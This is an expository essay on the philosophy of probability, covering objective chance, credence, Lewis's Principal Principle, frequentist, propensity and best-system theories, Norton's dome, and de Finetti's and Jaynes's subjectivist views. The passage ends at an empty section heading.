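# Probability as physical chance and as a measure of ignorance, and how both differ from approximation error

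## Three things that a probability can describe

Probability is a measure of how likely something is, on a scale from 0 for the impossible to 1 for the certain. Physicists, insurers, gamblers and weather forecasters all use the same mathematical rules to calculate with it, but philosophers have disputed for centuries what the numbers describe. The opening examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) include an election, a coin, the prospect of rain tomorrow and the decay of a radium atom, and it is not obvious that "probable" means the same thing in all four.

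A probability of one half can describe three things. A radium atom has a probability of one half of decaying within its half-life of about 1,600 years. A coin that someone has tossed and covered with a hand is heads up with probability one half. A surveyor who estimates the area of a round pond by counting grid squares on a map, and has no idea whether the estimate is too high or too low, gives each possibility a probability of one half.

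The statement about the atom concerns a physical process, and it would be just as true if nobody had ever heard of radium. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, even the fullest description of the atom does not determine when it will decay, though some physicists and philosophers reject that reading. A probability that belongs to a physical process whatever anyone believes is a **chance**, also called an objective or physical probability. *Chance versus Randomness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who insists that people do have this concept. They think a given radioactive atom has some likelihood of decaying in the next twelve months, and that nobody's opinion changes that likelihood. Chance belongs to the process, not the result. If one coin lands heads after a proper toss and someone sets another down heads up, the two look the same,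 but only the first came up heads by chance.

The covered coin has already landed, so no physical uncertainty remains about which face is up. The probability of one half describes the information of a person who cannot see the coin. If the tosser lifts a finger and peeks, her probability becomes 0 or 1 while a bystander's stays at one half, and neither has made a mistake. A **credence** is the degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that a person or other reasoner has in a claim. The encyclopedia article *Probability and Chance* gives an example of how chance and credence can differ. If meteorologists are wrong, the chance of a hurricane may be very low even though they and everyone who listens to them feel sure that one is coming. People normally want chance and credence to agree. Under Lewis's Principal Principle, someone who knows the chance of an event, and has no evidence that bypasses it,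 should have a credence equal to that chance.

Suppose the pond is a perfect circle with a radius of 10 metres, so that its area is 314.16 square metres, and the surveyor's count gave 317. The count is 2.84 square metres too high. This is an **approximation error**, the difference between the output of a simplified model or calculation and the exact value it stands in for. The error is an area, not a probability. If she repeats the count on the same grid, she will get the same error, whereas a second radium atom may well decay at a quite different time from the first. Her "one half" is a credence about the sign of the error, and she could remove that uncertainty without learning anything new about the pond, by multiplying the square of the radius by π.

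### The rules common to all probabilities

The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the standard axioms of probability in 1933. The first axiom is that no probability is negative. The second is that the probability of getting at least one of the possible results is 1. The third is that when two results exclude each other, the probability of getting one or the other is the sum of their probabilities. Each face of a fair die has probability 1/6, so the probability of rolling an odd number is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6, or one half. Adding works only for results that exclude each other. "Odd" and "less than 4" each have probability one half, but the probability of "odd or less than 4" is 4/6, not 1, because 1 and 3 belong to both groups and adding would count them twice.

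A **conditional probability** is the probability of one event given another. It equals the probability that both happen divided by the probability of the given event. When a fair die is thrown, the probability of a 1, given that the number is odd, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Two events are **independent** when learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other or, equivalently, when the probability that both happen is the product of their probabilities. On a single die, "odd" and "at most 2" are independent, because only the face 1 satisfies both, and 1/6 is 1/2 times 1/3. "Odd" and "at most 3" are not independent, because the probability that both happen is 1/3, while the product of their probabilities is 1/4. Separate throws of fair dice are usually assumed to be independent, so the probability of two 1s in two throws is 1/36.

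Variance and standard deviation describe how widely results scatter. The average result of a die, weighting each face by its probability, is 3.5. The **variance** is the average squared distance from 3.5, weighted in the same way, which is about 2.92. The **standard deviation** is the square root of the variance, about 1.71, and is in the same units as the die. A yes-or-no event, such as rolling a 6, can be written as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the event has probability p, its variance is p(1−p), which is 5/36 for rolling a 6. The variance is greatest, at one quarter, when p is one half, and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

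The axioms don't determine which probabilities to start from. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, a book that grew out of a 1795 lecture, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace (1902, English translation) considers the probability of throwing heads at least once in two tosses. There are four equally possible cases and three contain a head, so the answer is 3/4. His older contemporary d'Alembert had reasoned that a head on the first toss ends the game, which leaves three cases (heads; tails then heads; tails then tails). He gave each case a probability of 1/3, for an answer of 2/3. D'Alembert's numbers satisfy every axiom, but they are wrong for coins. The axioms also don't define what a probability is, since lengths and masses, expressed as fractions of a total, satisfy them too.

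### One word with two meanings

The confusion between chance and credence is as old as the mathematics of probability. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *Duality*, a chapter of *The Emergence of Probability* (Hacking, 2006), that probability emerged in the decade around 1660. Christiaan Huygens published the first textbook in 1657. Blaise Pascal applied the new reasoning to a wager on the existence of God, and the *Port Royal Logic* of 1662 contained the first numerical measurements of something called "probability". In the same year, the London merchant John Graunt published statistical inferences from records of deaths. Pascal's wager concerns what a person should believe, while death records concern what happens in a population, but the word "probability" came to be used for both.

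*The History of Emergences* (Daston, 2007), a review of Hacking's book, sets out his explanation of why one word, "probability", came to mean both physical chance and a measure of ignorance. On his account, a "probable" opinion had once meant an opinion backed by a respected authority. Renaissance physicians and alchemists then began to treat the signs they found in nature as testimony too, with God as the author, and this led to the idea that things themselves can give evidence, in degrees. Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell found the same idea of evidence centuries earlier, in ancient works on rhetoric and divination, and Hacking later acknowledged the force of their criticism. Their objection challenges his account of when and why the double meaning arose, but not the fact that the word has two meanings.

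Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who was writing at the time, already distinguished the two. Suárez's *Philosophy of Probability and Statistical Modelling* illustrates the difference with two English sentences. "It is possible that my child rode his bicycle" is about what the speaker does not know, while "it is possible for my child to ride his bicycle" is about what the child can do. Leibniz based probability on possibility, so his probability had both senses.

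In the following century the physical sense lost support. Newton's mechanics suggested that every event follows necessarily from earlier ones, and Laplace took this to its conclusion by imagining an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and could analyse all these data. Nothing would be uncertain to it. On this view, a molecule of vapour follows laws as strictly as a planet does, and the only difference is our ignorance. Laplace wrote that probability is relative "in part to this ignorance, in part to our knowledge", and he showed how it changes as we learn more. In one example, one of three urns, A, B and C, holds only black balls and the other two hold only white. Someone who knows only this should give probability 1/3 to drawing a black ball from C. That probability should rise to 1/2 when they learn that A holds white balls, and to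 1 when they learn that B does too, although the balls in C never change colour.

Yet Laplace's own definition was not purely about ignorance. He defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided the cases are "equally possible", by which he meant that we are equally undecided about them. *Probability and Chance* treats this as two definitions in one. Equal possibility seems to be a fact about the symmetry of a die, and equal indecision a fact about a gambler. For dice the two agree well enough that nobody had to choose between them. As people began to apply probability to testimony and scientific hypotheses, where there is often no physical chance, the definition split into two.

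In 1945 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed the names probability₁ and probability₂ for the two kinds of probability. Probability₂, his account of the physical kind, was the relative frequency of a property in the long run. Carnap thought the quarrel between the rival schools was futile, since each was describing a different concept and science needed both. His labels never caught on. Daston's own example is a forecast of a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. It might mean that the forecasters are 70% certain, that it has rained on 70% of similar days, that it will rain for 70% of the day, or that 70% of well-informed meteorologists expect rain. The official meaning is closest to the one about similar days, which also lends itself to checking the forecaster's calibration, meaning whether rain follows about 70% of such forecasts.

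Carnap's probability₁ was **evidential probability**, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim. It differs from credence because it doesn't depend on what anyone believes. The economist John Maynard Keynes had worked out a version in 1921, modeled on logic. The premises of a valid argument entail its conclusion completely, while evidence entails a conclusion partially, to some degree between 0 and 1. One black raven slightly supports the claim that the next raven will be black, and several hundred support it strongly. A man who has seen several hundred and still expects a white one is unreasonable because his credence in black is low when the evidential probability is high. Likewise, a bystander with a strong hunch about the covered coin may have a credence of 0.8 in heads although the evidence supports only 0.5. It is doubtful that evidence always supports one exact number,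 since people agree far less about degrees of support than about which arguments are valid. Those who think it doesn't can still distinguish credence from evidential support, because some credences fit the evidence badly on any view.

### Why a stochastic model does not imply an undetermined world

Much of science describes its subject with a **stochastic process**, which is a family of random variables (quantities whose values depend on how things turn out), usually ordered in time, together with a law for their joint probabilities. Repeated throws of a die are a simple example. Something can fit such a description without itself being undetermined.

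**Determinism** is the thesis that a system's complete state at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every later time. **Physical indeterminacy** is the failure of determinism, when the complete present state and the laws leave more than one outcome possible. Both concern the world, not what anyone can foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* treats determinism and predictability as logically unconnected, since a world can be deterministic even if no finite being inside it can calculate its future. Laplace's image of a vast intelligence able to calculate the future has encouraged people to confuse the two.

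Even a simple deterministic system can be described stochastically. The philosopher Charlotte Werndl illustrates this with the baker's system in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?* (2009). A particle bounces off a set of mirrors and keeps returning to a square with sides of length 1. If it was last at the point (x, y), it returns at (2x, y/2) when x is less than one half, and at (2x − 1, (y + 1)/2) otherwise. This transforms the square the way a baker kneads dough, stretching it to double its length, cutting it in the middle, and laying the right half on top of the left. Every point has exactly one successor, so the system is deterministic.

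Let an observer record only whether the particle is in the left or the right half of the square. If x is written in binary, the particle is on the left when the first digit after the point is 0 and on the right when it is 1. Doubling x shifts every digit one place to the left, and subtracting 1 where necessary removes the digit that has crossed the point, so the kth digit gives the kth observation. An x that begins 0.1011 produces right, left, right, right. The starting points that produce any particular run of n observations fill a region of the square with area 1/2ⁿ. If the probability that the particle starts in a region equals the area of that region, each run of n observations has probability 1/2ⁿ, as it would for n independent tosses of a fair coin.

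Looking more closely at this system does not remove all uncertainty about what will be observed next. Werndl proves that any observation that sorts its positions into a finite number of classes (more than one) leaves at least one observed value whose successor is not certain. Closer observation can still make a system look much less random. Suppose a ball is moving on a billiard table with a round obstacle. If an observer notes every thirty seconds which quarter of the table the ball is in, the record will look highly random. It will not look highly random if the observer notes the ball's position to within two centimetres every tenth of a second.

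Any stochastic process can also be replaced by a deterministic system that gives the same predictions. The system's "state" is the whole sequence of outcomes, past and future, and the observer reads off one entry at a time. Werndl calls this a cheat, philosophically speaking, and it is, because the state contains the outcomes from the start. The baker's system doesn't use this trick. A good fit between a stochastic model and a record of outcomes is therefore not enough to establish whether the world is undetermined. The case has to rest on the physics of whatever produced the outcomes.

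The coin-toss law for the baker's system is exact, so the stochastic model contains no approximation error, but a calculation of the particle's path may contain a lot. Suppose a computer stores only the first ten binary digits of x. It gets the first ten observations right. After that only zeros remain, so it puts the particle on the left forever, while the real particle keeps crossing from side to side. This error comes from the rounding, and it is the same each time the computer repeats the calculation from the same starting point.

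Indeterminacy can exist without probabilities. The philosopher John Norton described a ball at rest on top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape. Newton's laws allow the ball to stay there forever, and they also allow it to start sliding at any moment and in any direction. Some philosophers doubt that the dome is a proper Newtonian system. If it is, the laws and the ball's complete present state allow many futures, and Newtonian mechanics gives none of them a probability.

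## What it means for an event to have an objective chance

Newtonian mechanics allows the ball on Norton's dome many possible futures but assigns them no probabilities. Physics does assign probabilities to a radium atom's possible futures, such as roughly 0.0004 for decaying within the next year. Philosophers agree much more about the conditions such a probability must meet to count as a chance than about what a chance is.

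Most philosophers of chance accept four requirements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance* discusses. Chances must guide belief in the way that Lewis's Principal Principle describes. An outcome that has some chance of happening must be possible in the actual circumstances. The frequencies of outcomes in similar trials must be evidence about the chance, because it would be irrational to hold an opinion about a coin that no run of tosses could change. And exact duplicates of a trial, under the same laws, must have the same chances. For example, two radium atoms that are alike in every respect cannot have different half-lives, such as 1,600 and 1,700 years.

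We also ordinarily speak of the chance of events that happen only once. Suppose a mint makes a single coin with a two-thirds chance of landing heads, and someone tosses it once before melting it down. The reasonable credence in heads is two thirds. The coin's two faces can't explain this, since they would suggest one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar case to argue that a single toss has a chance of its own. An objective chance would then have to apply to single events and guide reasonable credence. Whether anything in the world meets these requirements is a further question. If nothing does, the natural conclusion is that there are no chances.

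### The Principal Principle

Lewis's 1980 paper *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* uses a short questionnaire to work out the link between chance and belief. For example, if a person is certain that a coin to be tossed at noon has a 50% chance of landing heads, she should obviously be 50% confident that it will.

Now she learns that the coin's centre of mass is off-centre, that it has landed heads 86 times in 100 tosses, and that duplicates of it have landed heads about 90% of the time over thousands of tosses. Yet she remains certain that the chance of heads at noon is 50%. Lewis says her credence in heads should still be 50%. The earlier tosses bear on the noon toss only through what they indicate about its chance, and she is already certain of that. He compares them to fingerprints on a trigger, which add nothing to the case once it is settled that the suspect fired the gun.

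Her certainty that the coin is fair is strange, because a fair coin gives exactly 86 heads in 100 tosses with a probability of about 3.5 in 100 trillion, and almost anyone else would conclude that the coin was biased. Lewis grants that her certainty may be unreasonable, but he asks what she should believe about the toss given that certainty. That question has an answer even if she shouldn't be certain, just as a moral code can forbid robbery and still require robbers to rob only the rich.

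A more sensible person spreads her credence over several possible chances. In Lewis's example, she gives credence 27% to the chance of heads being 50%, 22% to its being 35%, and 51% to its being 80%. Her credence in heads should be the average of these chances weighted by her credence in each, which is 62%. Past tosses matter a great deal to her credence. Suppose she sees eight heads in ten tosses. The probability of that result is 30% if the chance of heads is 80%, but only 4.4% if the chance is 50% and 0.4% if it is 35%. She multiplies each credence by the corresponding probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Her credence that the chance is 80% rises to 92%, and her credence in heads on the next toss rises to about 78%.

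Lewis condensed his answers into a formula, the **Principal Principle**:

C(A | XE) = x

C is a reasonable person's credence function before she has any evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". A is a claim, such as "the noon toss lands heads". X is the proposition that the chance of A, at some time t, is x. E is any other evidence that is **admissible** at t. According to the formula, her credence in A given X and E should be x, whatever E contains.

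The principle would be empty if no evidence were admissible, and it would contradict itself if all evidence were. Evidence is admissible if it affects credence in the outcome only by affecting credence in the outcome's chance. Lewis gave no exact definition, but he thought that two kinds of information generally qualify. One is information about the past up to time t, including every earlier toss and every detail of the coin, the tosser and the surrounding air. The other is information about how chances depend on circumstances, for example that any coin with a certain structure has a 50% chance of heads. A witness's report of how the noon toss came out is not admissible at noon. Someone who hears in the afternoon that nine of ten tosses landed heads, and that the noon toss was one of the ten, should be far more than 50% confident that the noon toss landed heads, even if she is sure that its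 chance of heads at noon was exactly 50%.

The principle also implies that chances obey the ordinary rules of probability. Reasonable credences obey these rules, even after someone takes in new evidence, and they equal the chances when a person knows the chances and has no inadmissible evidence.

Lewis believed that the principle captured everything we know about chance. Few philosophers now go that far, as Ismael observes in *On Chance (or, Why I am Only a Half-Humean)*, though nearly all accept something close to the principle as a constraint. Frank Arntzenius and Ned Hall showed that the principle isn't enough by constructing probability functions that satisfy it but behave so oddly that nobody would call them chances.

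### Why chance changes with time

Lewis's definition includes a time t because the same event can have different chances at different times. He imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork, hoping to reach the centre by noon. Her chance of success may be 42% at the start. By 11:30 she has strayed into a region from which the centre is harder to reach, and her chance has fallen to 26%. By 11:45 it has risen to 78%. She arrives at 11:49, and from then on the chance that she reaches the centre by noon is 100%.

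The Principal Principle explains the last step. At 11:50 her arrival is in the past, so it is admissible evidence. Anyone who takes it into account must be certain that she reached the centre by noon, so the chance at 11:50 must be 1. In the same way, any event that has already happened has a chance of 1. Lewis generally counted facts about the past as admissible, but he allowed for odd exceptions, such as a past containing time travellers who had already seen how future tosses come out.

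Just before the covered coin is tossed, the chance of heads is one half. Once it has landed, the chance is 1 if it shows heads and 0 if it shows tails. A bystander who can't see the coin knows that the chance is now 0 or 1 but doesn't know which, so she gives each possibility a credence of one half. Her credence in heads is the weighted average, ½ × 1 + ½ × 0, which is still one half even though the chance has changed. This doesn't violate the Principal Principle, which requires credence to match chance only for someone who knows the chance. When people say that a coin that has already landed has "a 50% chance" of being heads, they must mean either the chance before the toss or their own credence.

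When people state an event's chance without saying when it has that chance, they usually mean at the start of the period in question. For example, a radium atom has a three-quarters chance, at the start, of decaying within 3,200 years. If it is still intact after 1,600 years, its chance of decaying in the remaining 1,600 is one half.

### Chance as frequency

The simplest theory of chance identifies chances with frequencies. In 1876 John Venn, discussing the proportion of boys and girls among births, wrote that "probability is nothing but that proportion". On this view, known as **finite frequentism**, a coin's chance of heads is the fraction of all its tosses, past and future, that land heads. The theory is attractive because it posits only events that actually occur. Anyone can find a chance by counting, and nobody needs to explain why chances and frequencies tend to agree.

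Finite frequentism ties chances too closely to actual frequencies. A coin tossed only once has a chance of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its shape. A coin that is never tossed has no chance of heads at all, although a coin that nobody measures still has a diameter. Any coin tossed an odd number of times counts as biased. The theory also assigns chances where there are none. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alan Hájek groups himself with the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle and Mount Everest. Two of the four are under seven feet tall, but it would be odd to conclude that Hájek has a one-half chance of being under seven feet tall.

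Some frequentists therefore turned from actual trials to imaginary ones. In *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism*, Hájek attacks the version in which the probability is p if the frequency would tend to p in an infinite series of trials. This helps with the coin that nobody tosses, but it is no longer a theory about events that occur. Lewis doubted that there is any fact about which infinite series a particular coin would produce. A fair coin might produce any of countless series, and in some of them the frequency of heads does not tend to one half.

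A limiting frequency also depends on the order of the results. Half of the whole numbers are even, but if someone lists them as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on, with an even number in every fourth place, the frequency of even numbers tends to one quarter. If coin tosses take place on a train that shunts back and forth, listing them from west to east gives a different order from listing them by time, and it isn't clear why time should take priority over space.

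Both versions of frequentism need a rule for which trials count. The same man can be counted among males, non-smokers or philosophy professors, and presumably a different fraction of each group lives to 80, so he seems to have no single chance of doing so. The mathematician Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, accepted this consequence and held that the "probability of death" of a single person "has no meaning at all for us". Other theories of chance also face this **reference class problem**, because identical trials must have identical chances and every theory therefore needs some account of which trials are alike. But frequentism needs that account before it can assign any number.

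Frequencies are still good evidence. Lewis derived from the Principal Principle the usual formula for independent tosses, each with chance h of heads. The chance of getting exactly k heads in n tosses is

[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × hᵏ(1 − h)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For a fair coin, the chance that between 45% and 55% of the tosses land heads is about 73% in 100 tosses and about 99.9% in 1,000. Frequentism is right that the frequency of heads is likely to be close to the chance of heads over many tosses. But chance and frequency can't be the same thing, because a fair coin has some chance of producing any possible frequency of heads, from 0 to 1. In a million tosses, the chance of getting heads exactly half the time is only about 1 in 1,250.

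### Chance as propensity

In another theory, chance is a physical tendency. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1910 that a die has a "would-be", a property rather like a person's habit. Karl Popper took up a similar idea in 1957 to make sense of statements in quantum mechanics about single atoms. He called the tendency a **propensity** and attributed it to the whole arrangement for throwing the die, whereas Peirce had attributed it to the die itself.

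Propensity theorists disagree about whether the tendency is to produce long-run frequencies or single outcomes. On Popper's early view, a fair die has a very strong tendency to land on 3 about a sixth of the time in a long series of throws. Ronald Giere held that it has a weak tendency, of strength 1/6, to land on 3 on a single throw. Giere's version applies directly to a coin tossed only once, but it does not explain how a tendency in each toss leads to a stable frequency over many. Popper's version relies so heavily on long-run frequencies that critics suspect it is a form of frequentism.

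The best argument for propensities is that they seem to explain why chance events produce such regular results that casinos and insurance companies make money year after year. A tendency present in every spin of the wheel would account for this regularity, which is hard to explain if chances only describe how events have turned out. Ismael thinks this argument begs the question, because opponents of propensities deny that the regularity needs further explanation. Some critics also doubt that propensities really explain it, and compare the argument to that of Molière's doctor, who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Christopher Hitchcock complains that calling something a propensity "does little to indicate just what this property is".

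Paul Humphreys raised a more technical difficulty in 1985. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 10,000 have an illness. A test gives a positive result for 90 of them, and also for 495 of the 9,900 who are healthy. An ill person then has a propensity of 0.9 to test positive. The rules of probability also let us calculate the probability that someone who tests positive is ill, which is 90/585, or about 15%. But this second probability is not a propensity of the positive result, because the patient was already ill or healthy before the test. Causes act in only one direction, while the probability calculus allows conditional probabilities in both, so it seems that propensities are not probabilities.

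Humphreys' paradox has led some philosophers, such as James Fetzer and Donald Nute, to propose a special calculus for propensities, understood as causal tendencies. Others keep the usual probability calculus but accept that "propensity" covers two things, a causal tendency and a quantity that guides belief. Lewis's chances avoid the paradox because he defines a conditional chance as one chance divided by another, and a ratio need not measure a tendency. A propensity theorist can adopt this definition, but then at least some chances are not propensities.

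### Chance as part of the best summary of events

Lewis himself hoped to do without basic tendencies. He favoured the view, called **Humean** after David Hume, that the world consists of particular events and that laws and chances are patterns in them. In 1973 he proposed that the laws of nature are the theorems of the best system for summarising everything that ever happens, and in 1994 he built an account of chance on the same idea. The best system strikes the best balance between simplicity and strength, Lewis's word for how informative a theory is. This rules out both a complete list of events, which would be far too complicated, and a simple theory with almost no content.

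Probabilistic theories are also judged on a third virtue, **fit**, which is how probable a theory makes the actual history. Suppose a world consists of 1,000 coin tosses, of which 500 are heads in no discernible pattern. A theory that gives each toss a ½ chance of heads makes that exact sequence about 700 million times more probable than a theory that gives each a 0.6 chance. The ½ theory is also far shorter than a list of the results. So the chance of heads in that world is ½. In general, the chances are those assigned by the probabilistic laws of the best system.

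Lewis's best-system approach handles some of the worst cases for frequentism. An atom of a very rare kind can have a chance of decaying because a general law covers atoms of many kinds. The proportion of short things among Hájek and his companions isn't a chance because no good summary of the world would mention it. Lewis also thought he could see, if dimly, why knowing about frequencies and symmetries should affect what people believe, but he couldn't see why knowing about a primitive feature of the world should do so just because somebody had decided to call it chance. Hall replied that believers in primitive chances can treat the Principal Principle as part of what the word "chance" means. Barry Loewer also defends the best-system approach, and he extends it to deterministic theories, an extension Lewis did not accept.

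In *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, Hoefer (2007) keeps the idea that chances depend only on actual events but drops the claim that laws do too. His best system is a system of chances for creatures like us, and could include chances that trains run on time. He deduces the Principal Principle for these chances.

Simplicity is a weak point in Lewis's version, because any theory becomes short if it is abbreviated to a single letter. Lewis answered that theories must be compared in a language whose terms pick out natural properties, but many of his fellow empiricists would rather not rely on a distinction between natural and other properties. A deeper worry is that the events that occur may not reflect the chances. Ismael considers a world where about half of all tosses land heads, so the best system gives heads a chance of 50%. That system allows for the possibility that every toss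 lands heads. But in a world where every toss did, the best system would give heads a chance of 100%. Lewis's definition therefore implies that the outcome the first system treats as a lucky accident would be a world with different chances.

### Undermining and the New Principle

Lewis had seen in 1980 that this brings any Humean theory into conflict with the Principal Principle. Suppose, for example, that a coin is only ever tossed four times and lands heads twice, and that chance is frequency, so the chance of heads is ½. Before the first toss, the chance of four heads is then 1/16. Someone who knows that the chance of heads is ½ should therefore, by the Principal Principle, have a credence of 1/16 in four heads. But if all four tosses landed heads, the chance of heads would be 1. Since she knows that the chance is ½, she can be certain that four heads won't happen, so her credence should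 be 0. Four heads is an **undermining future**, one that has some chance of happening but would make the present chances different if it did.

In the 1990s Lewis, Hall and Michael Thau replaced the principle with a **New Principle**. In one version the formula is still C(A | XE) = x, but X is now the proposition that the chance of A *given E* is x, where E includes whatever the person knows about the chances themselves. In the example, E includes the fact that exactly two of the four tosses land heads. The chance of four heads given that fact is 0, so her credence is also 0, which removes the contradiction.

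The two principles can still assign different credences to ordinary events, but the difference is usually tiny. Suppose the first of the four tosses lands heads. The old principle gives a credence of ½ in heads on the second toss, while the New Principle gives ⅓ because only one head remains among three tosses. With a million tosses and half a million heads, the New Principle would give 499,999/999,999, about half a millionth less than ½. Lewis concluded that nothing obeys the old principle perfectly, but that something comes close enough to deserve the name "chance".

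Not everyone accepts the repair, or the need for it. Finn (2014), in *Humean Supervenience Rebugged*, argues that Lewis misdiagnosed the problem and that it remains. Vranas, in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?*, argues that the old principle may never have contradicted the Humean view. *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug* proposes rejecting the assumption that using chances to guide belief means treating the theory of chance as part of one's evidence. Those who take chances to be basic features of the world can keep the old principle. On their view a fair coin can land heads a million times and still be fair, so there are no undermining futures. This is an advantage, but they still have to explain what the basic feature is.

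### Possible futures without chances

Anything with a chance strictly between 0 and 1 must be able to happen and able not to happen. The reverse does not hold, and Norton's dome is the clearest case. Norton, in *The Dome*, specifies a dome whose surface, at a distance r from the top measured along the surface, lies (2/3g)r^(3/2) below the top, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. On this shape the outward force on a ball of unit mass is the square root of r, and Newton's second law becomes

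d²r/dt² = √r

A ball at rest at the top can stay there forever, with r = 0 at all times. It can also stay until any time T and then slide off, with r = (t − T)⁴/144 from then on. Differentiating this twice gives (t − T)²/12, which is the square root of r, as required.

This is less surprising if you picture the motion in reverse. Someone could push a ball up from the rim with exactly the speed needed for it to stop at the top and stay there. Newton's laws also allow the reverse of this motion, in which the ball sits at the top and then slides down. The argument fails on a hemispherical dome, where the climbing ball would keep approaching the top but never reach it.

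Critics have suggested that the dome is unphysical, or that some unstated condition of Newtonian mechanics rules it out. One candidate is the Lipschitz condition, which guarantees a single solution, and Norton began with a textbook equation that violates it and worked back to a surface. Norton (2008), in a later article with the same main title, *The Dome*, replies that such a condition may exclude good systems too. His example concerns what Newton's laws allow, and he writes of the ball's departure that "it did because it could". He agrees that nobody could build the dome, since quantum mechanics forbids placing a ball exactly at the top and exactly at rest.

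The missing probabilities are hard to supply. The dome's symmetry makes it natural to treat all directions as equally likely, but there is no similar way to treat all times as equally likely. If the ball were as likely to leave in any one second as in any other, each of these probabilities would have to be zero, because infinitely many equal positive numbers add up to more than 1. The probability that the ball ever leaves would then also be zero.

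One could suppose instead that, as long as the ball is still at the top, its probability of leaving within the next second is always the same. The probability that it is still there after time t is then e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average waiting time. Radium atoms decay by the same law, with a τ of about 2,300 years, which physicists estimate by counting decays. For the dome, Newton's laws, gravity and the shape of the surface are compatible with a τ of one second or a million years, so anyone who picks a value adds a new property to the system. A person watching the ball may still have a credence that it will leave within the hour, but there is no objective chance of that event for the credence to match.

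## Probability as a measure of ignorance

Someone watching the ball on Norton's dome has credences, but there are no chances for them to match. Some statisticians and physicists think that everyone is always in this position, and that every probability, even one in a physics textbook, describes what somebody knows. John Stuart Mill held a similar view in the nineteenth century. He wrote in *A System of Logic* that every event is "in itself certain, not probable", and that its probability is only the degree to which we have grounds for expecting it.

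For the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, probabilities exist as the degrees of belief of a person whose beliefs are consistent with one another. He put this view bluntly in the preface to his *Theory of Probability*, writing in capitals that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". Many readers have taken the sentence as a rejection of probability altogether. Costa (2026) explains in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”* that de Finetti was rejecting only the idea that things have probabilities in the way they have masses and temperatures.

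### Why degrees of belief obey the laws of probability

People can believe what they like, so it is not obvious that their degrees of belief should satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms. De Finetti and the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey independently found a reason in the late 1920s, which the philosopher Donald Gillies explains with a bet in *The subjective theory*. A psychologist, Ms A, wants to measure Mr B's credence that it will rain tomorrow. He names a number q. She then chooses a stake S, he pays her q × S, and she pays him S if it rains. S can be negative, which reverses the payments. Since he doesn't know whether S will be positive or negative when he names q, his safest course is to name his true credence.

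Suppose he names 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain. She sets both stakes at £10, so he pays her £12 and gets £10 back whatever the weather. If he had named 0.4 for each, she would have set both stakes at minus £10, and he would have received £8 and paid out £10. He is safe from a certain loss only if the two numbers add up to 1. Credences that rule out a certain loss are called **coherent**, and Ramsey and de Finetti proved that credences are coherent if and only if they satisfy the axioms of probability. The same kind of argument gives the rule for conditional probabilities, using bets that are cancelled if the condition fails.

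The proof makes no use of physical chance, so the mathematics of probability applies to ignorance about a covered coin as well as to the decay of radium. But coherence only constrains how credences combine. A credence of 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain is as coherent as 0.2 and 0.8, and de Finetti accepted that two reasonable people with the same evidence may disagree. He used to have his students assign probabilities to the results of Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in. The porter knew the most about football and nearly always did best. The American physicist E. T. Jaynes, by contrast, held that two rational people with the same information should ideally assign the same probabilities.

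### The mind projection fallacy

Jaynes also strongly criticized the idea of physical probability. In *Clearing Up Mysteries* (1989), he argued that people project their own thoughts onto the world, much as a projector casts images from a film onto a screen. He called this the **mind projection fallacy**. *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990) distinguishes two forms of it. In one, people mistake what they have imagined for a real property of nature, as ancient people did when they believed a god controlled the weather. In the other, they mistake their own ignorance for indeterminacy in nature. Jaynes thought the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics made the second mistake.

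Jaynes's remedy is to keep probabilities apart from frequencies. A frequency is a measurable fact about the world, such as how many of a hundred draws from an urn were red. A probability represents somebody's state of knowledge. If a forecast based on good reasoning fails, the forecaster has learned that her information was missing some factor. Jaynes compares rejecting the method of reasoning after such a failure to disconnecting a fire alarm because it keeps ringing.

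One of Jaynes's arguments uses an urn that holds ten balls, three of them red. Someone draws two balls without putting the first one back. If the first ball is red, the probability that the second is red falls from 3/10 to 2/9, because the first draw removed a red ball. If we learn only that the second ball was red, the probability that the first was red is also 2/9, although the second draw can't have affected the first. So a conditional probability need not measure a physical influence, and anyone who assumes it must will get the wrong answer for this urn. Jaynes thought this refuted Popper's propensity theory. Humphreys raised the same difficulty, which is not a problem for Lewis's account of chance.

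Jaynes also argues that no experiment can show that an event has no cause, only that nobody has found one. He points out that one could write a hundred computer programs that each use a complicated rule to calculate the time of the next event from the times of earlier ones, and that all produce the same long-run frequencies as a truly random process. An experimenter who didn't know a program's rule would have almost no hope of discovering it by collecting more data, and might conclude that there wasn't one.

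It is a fallacy to infer that an event has no cause because we know of none. This agrees with Werndl's finding that a record of outcomes can't settle whether the world is deterministic. But it is also a fallacy to infer that there is a hidden cause because there could be one, so the record can't establish a hidden rule either. Physicists have more to go on than bare records, because Bell's theorem lets them test whole classes of hidden causes at once.

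### The biased coin and the robot

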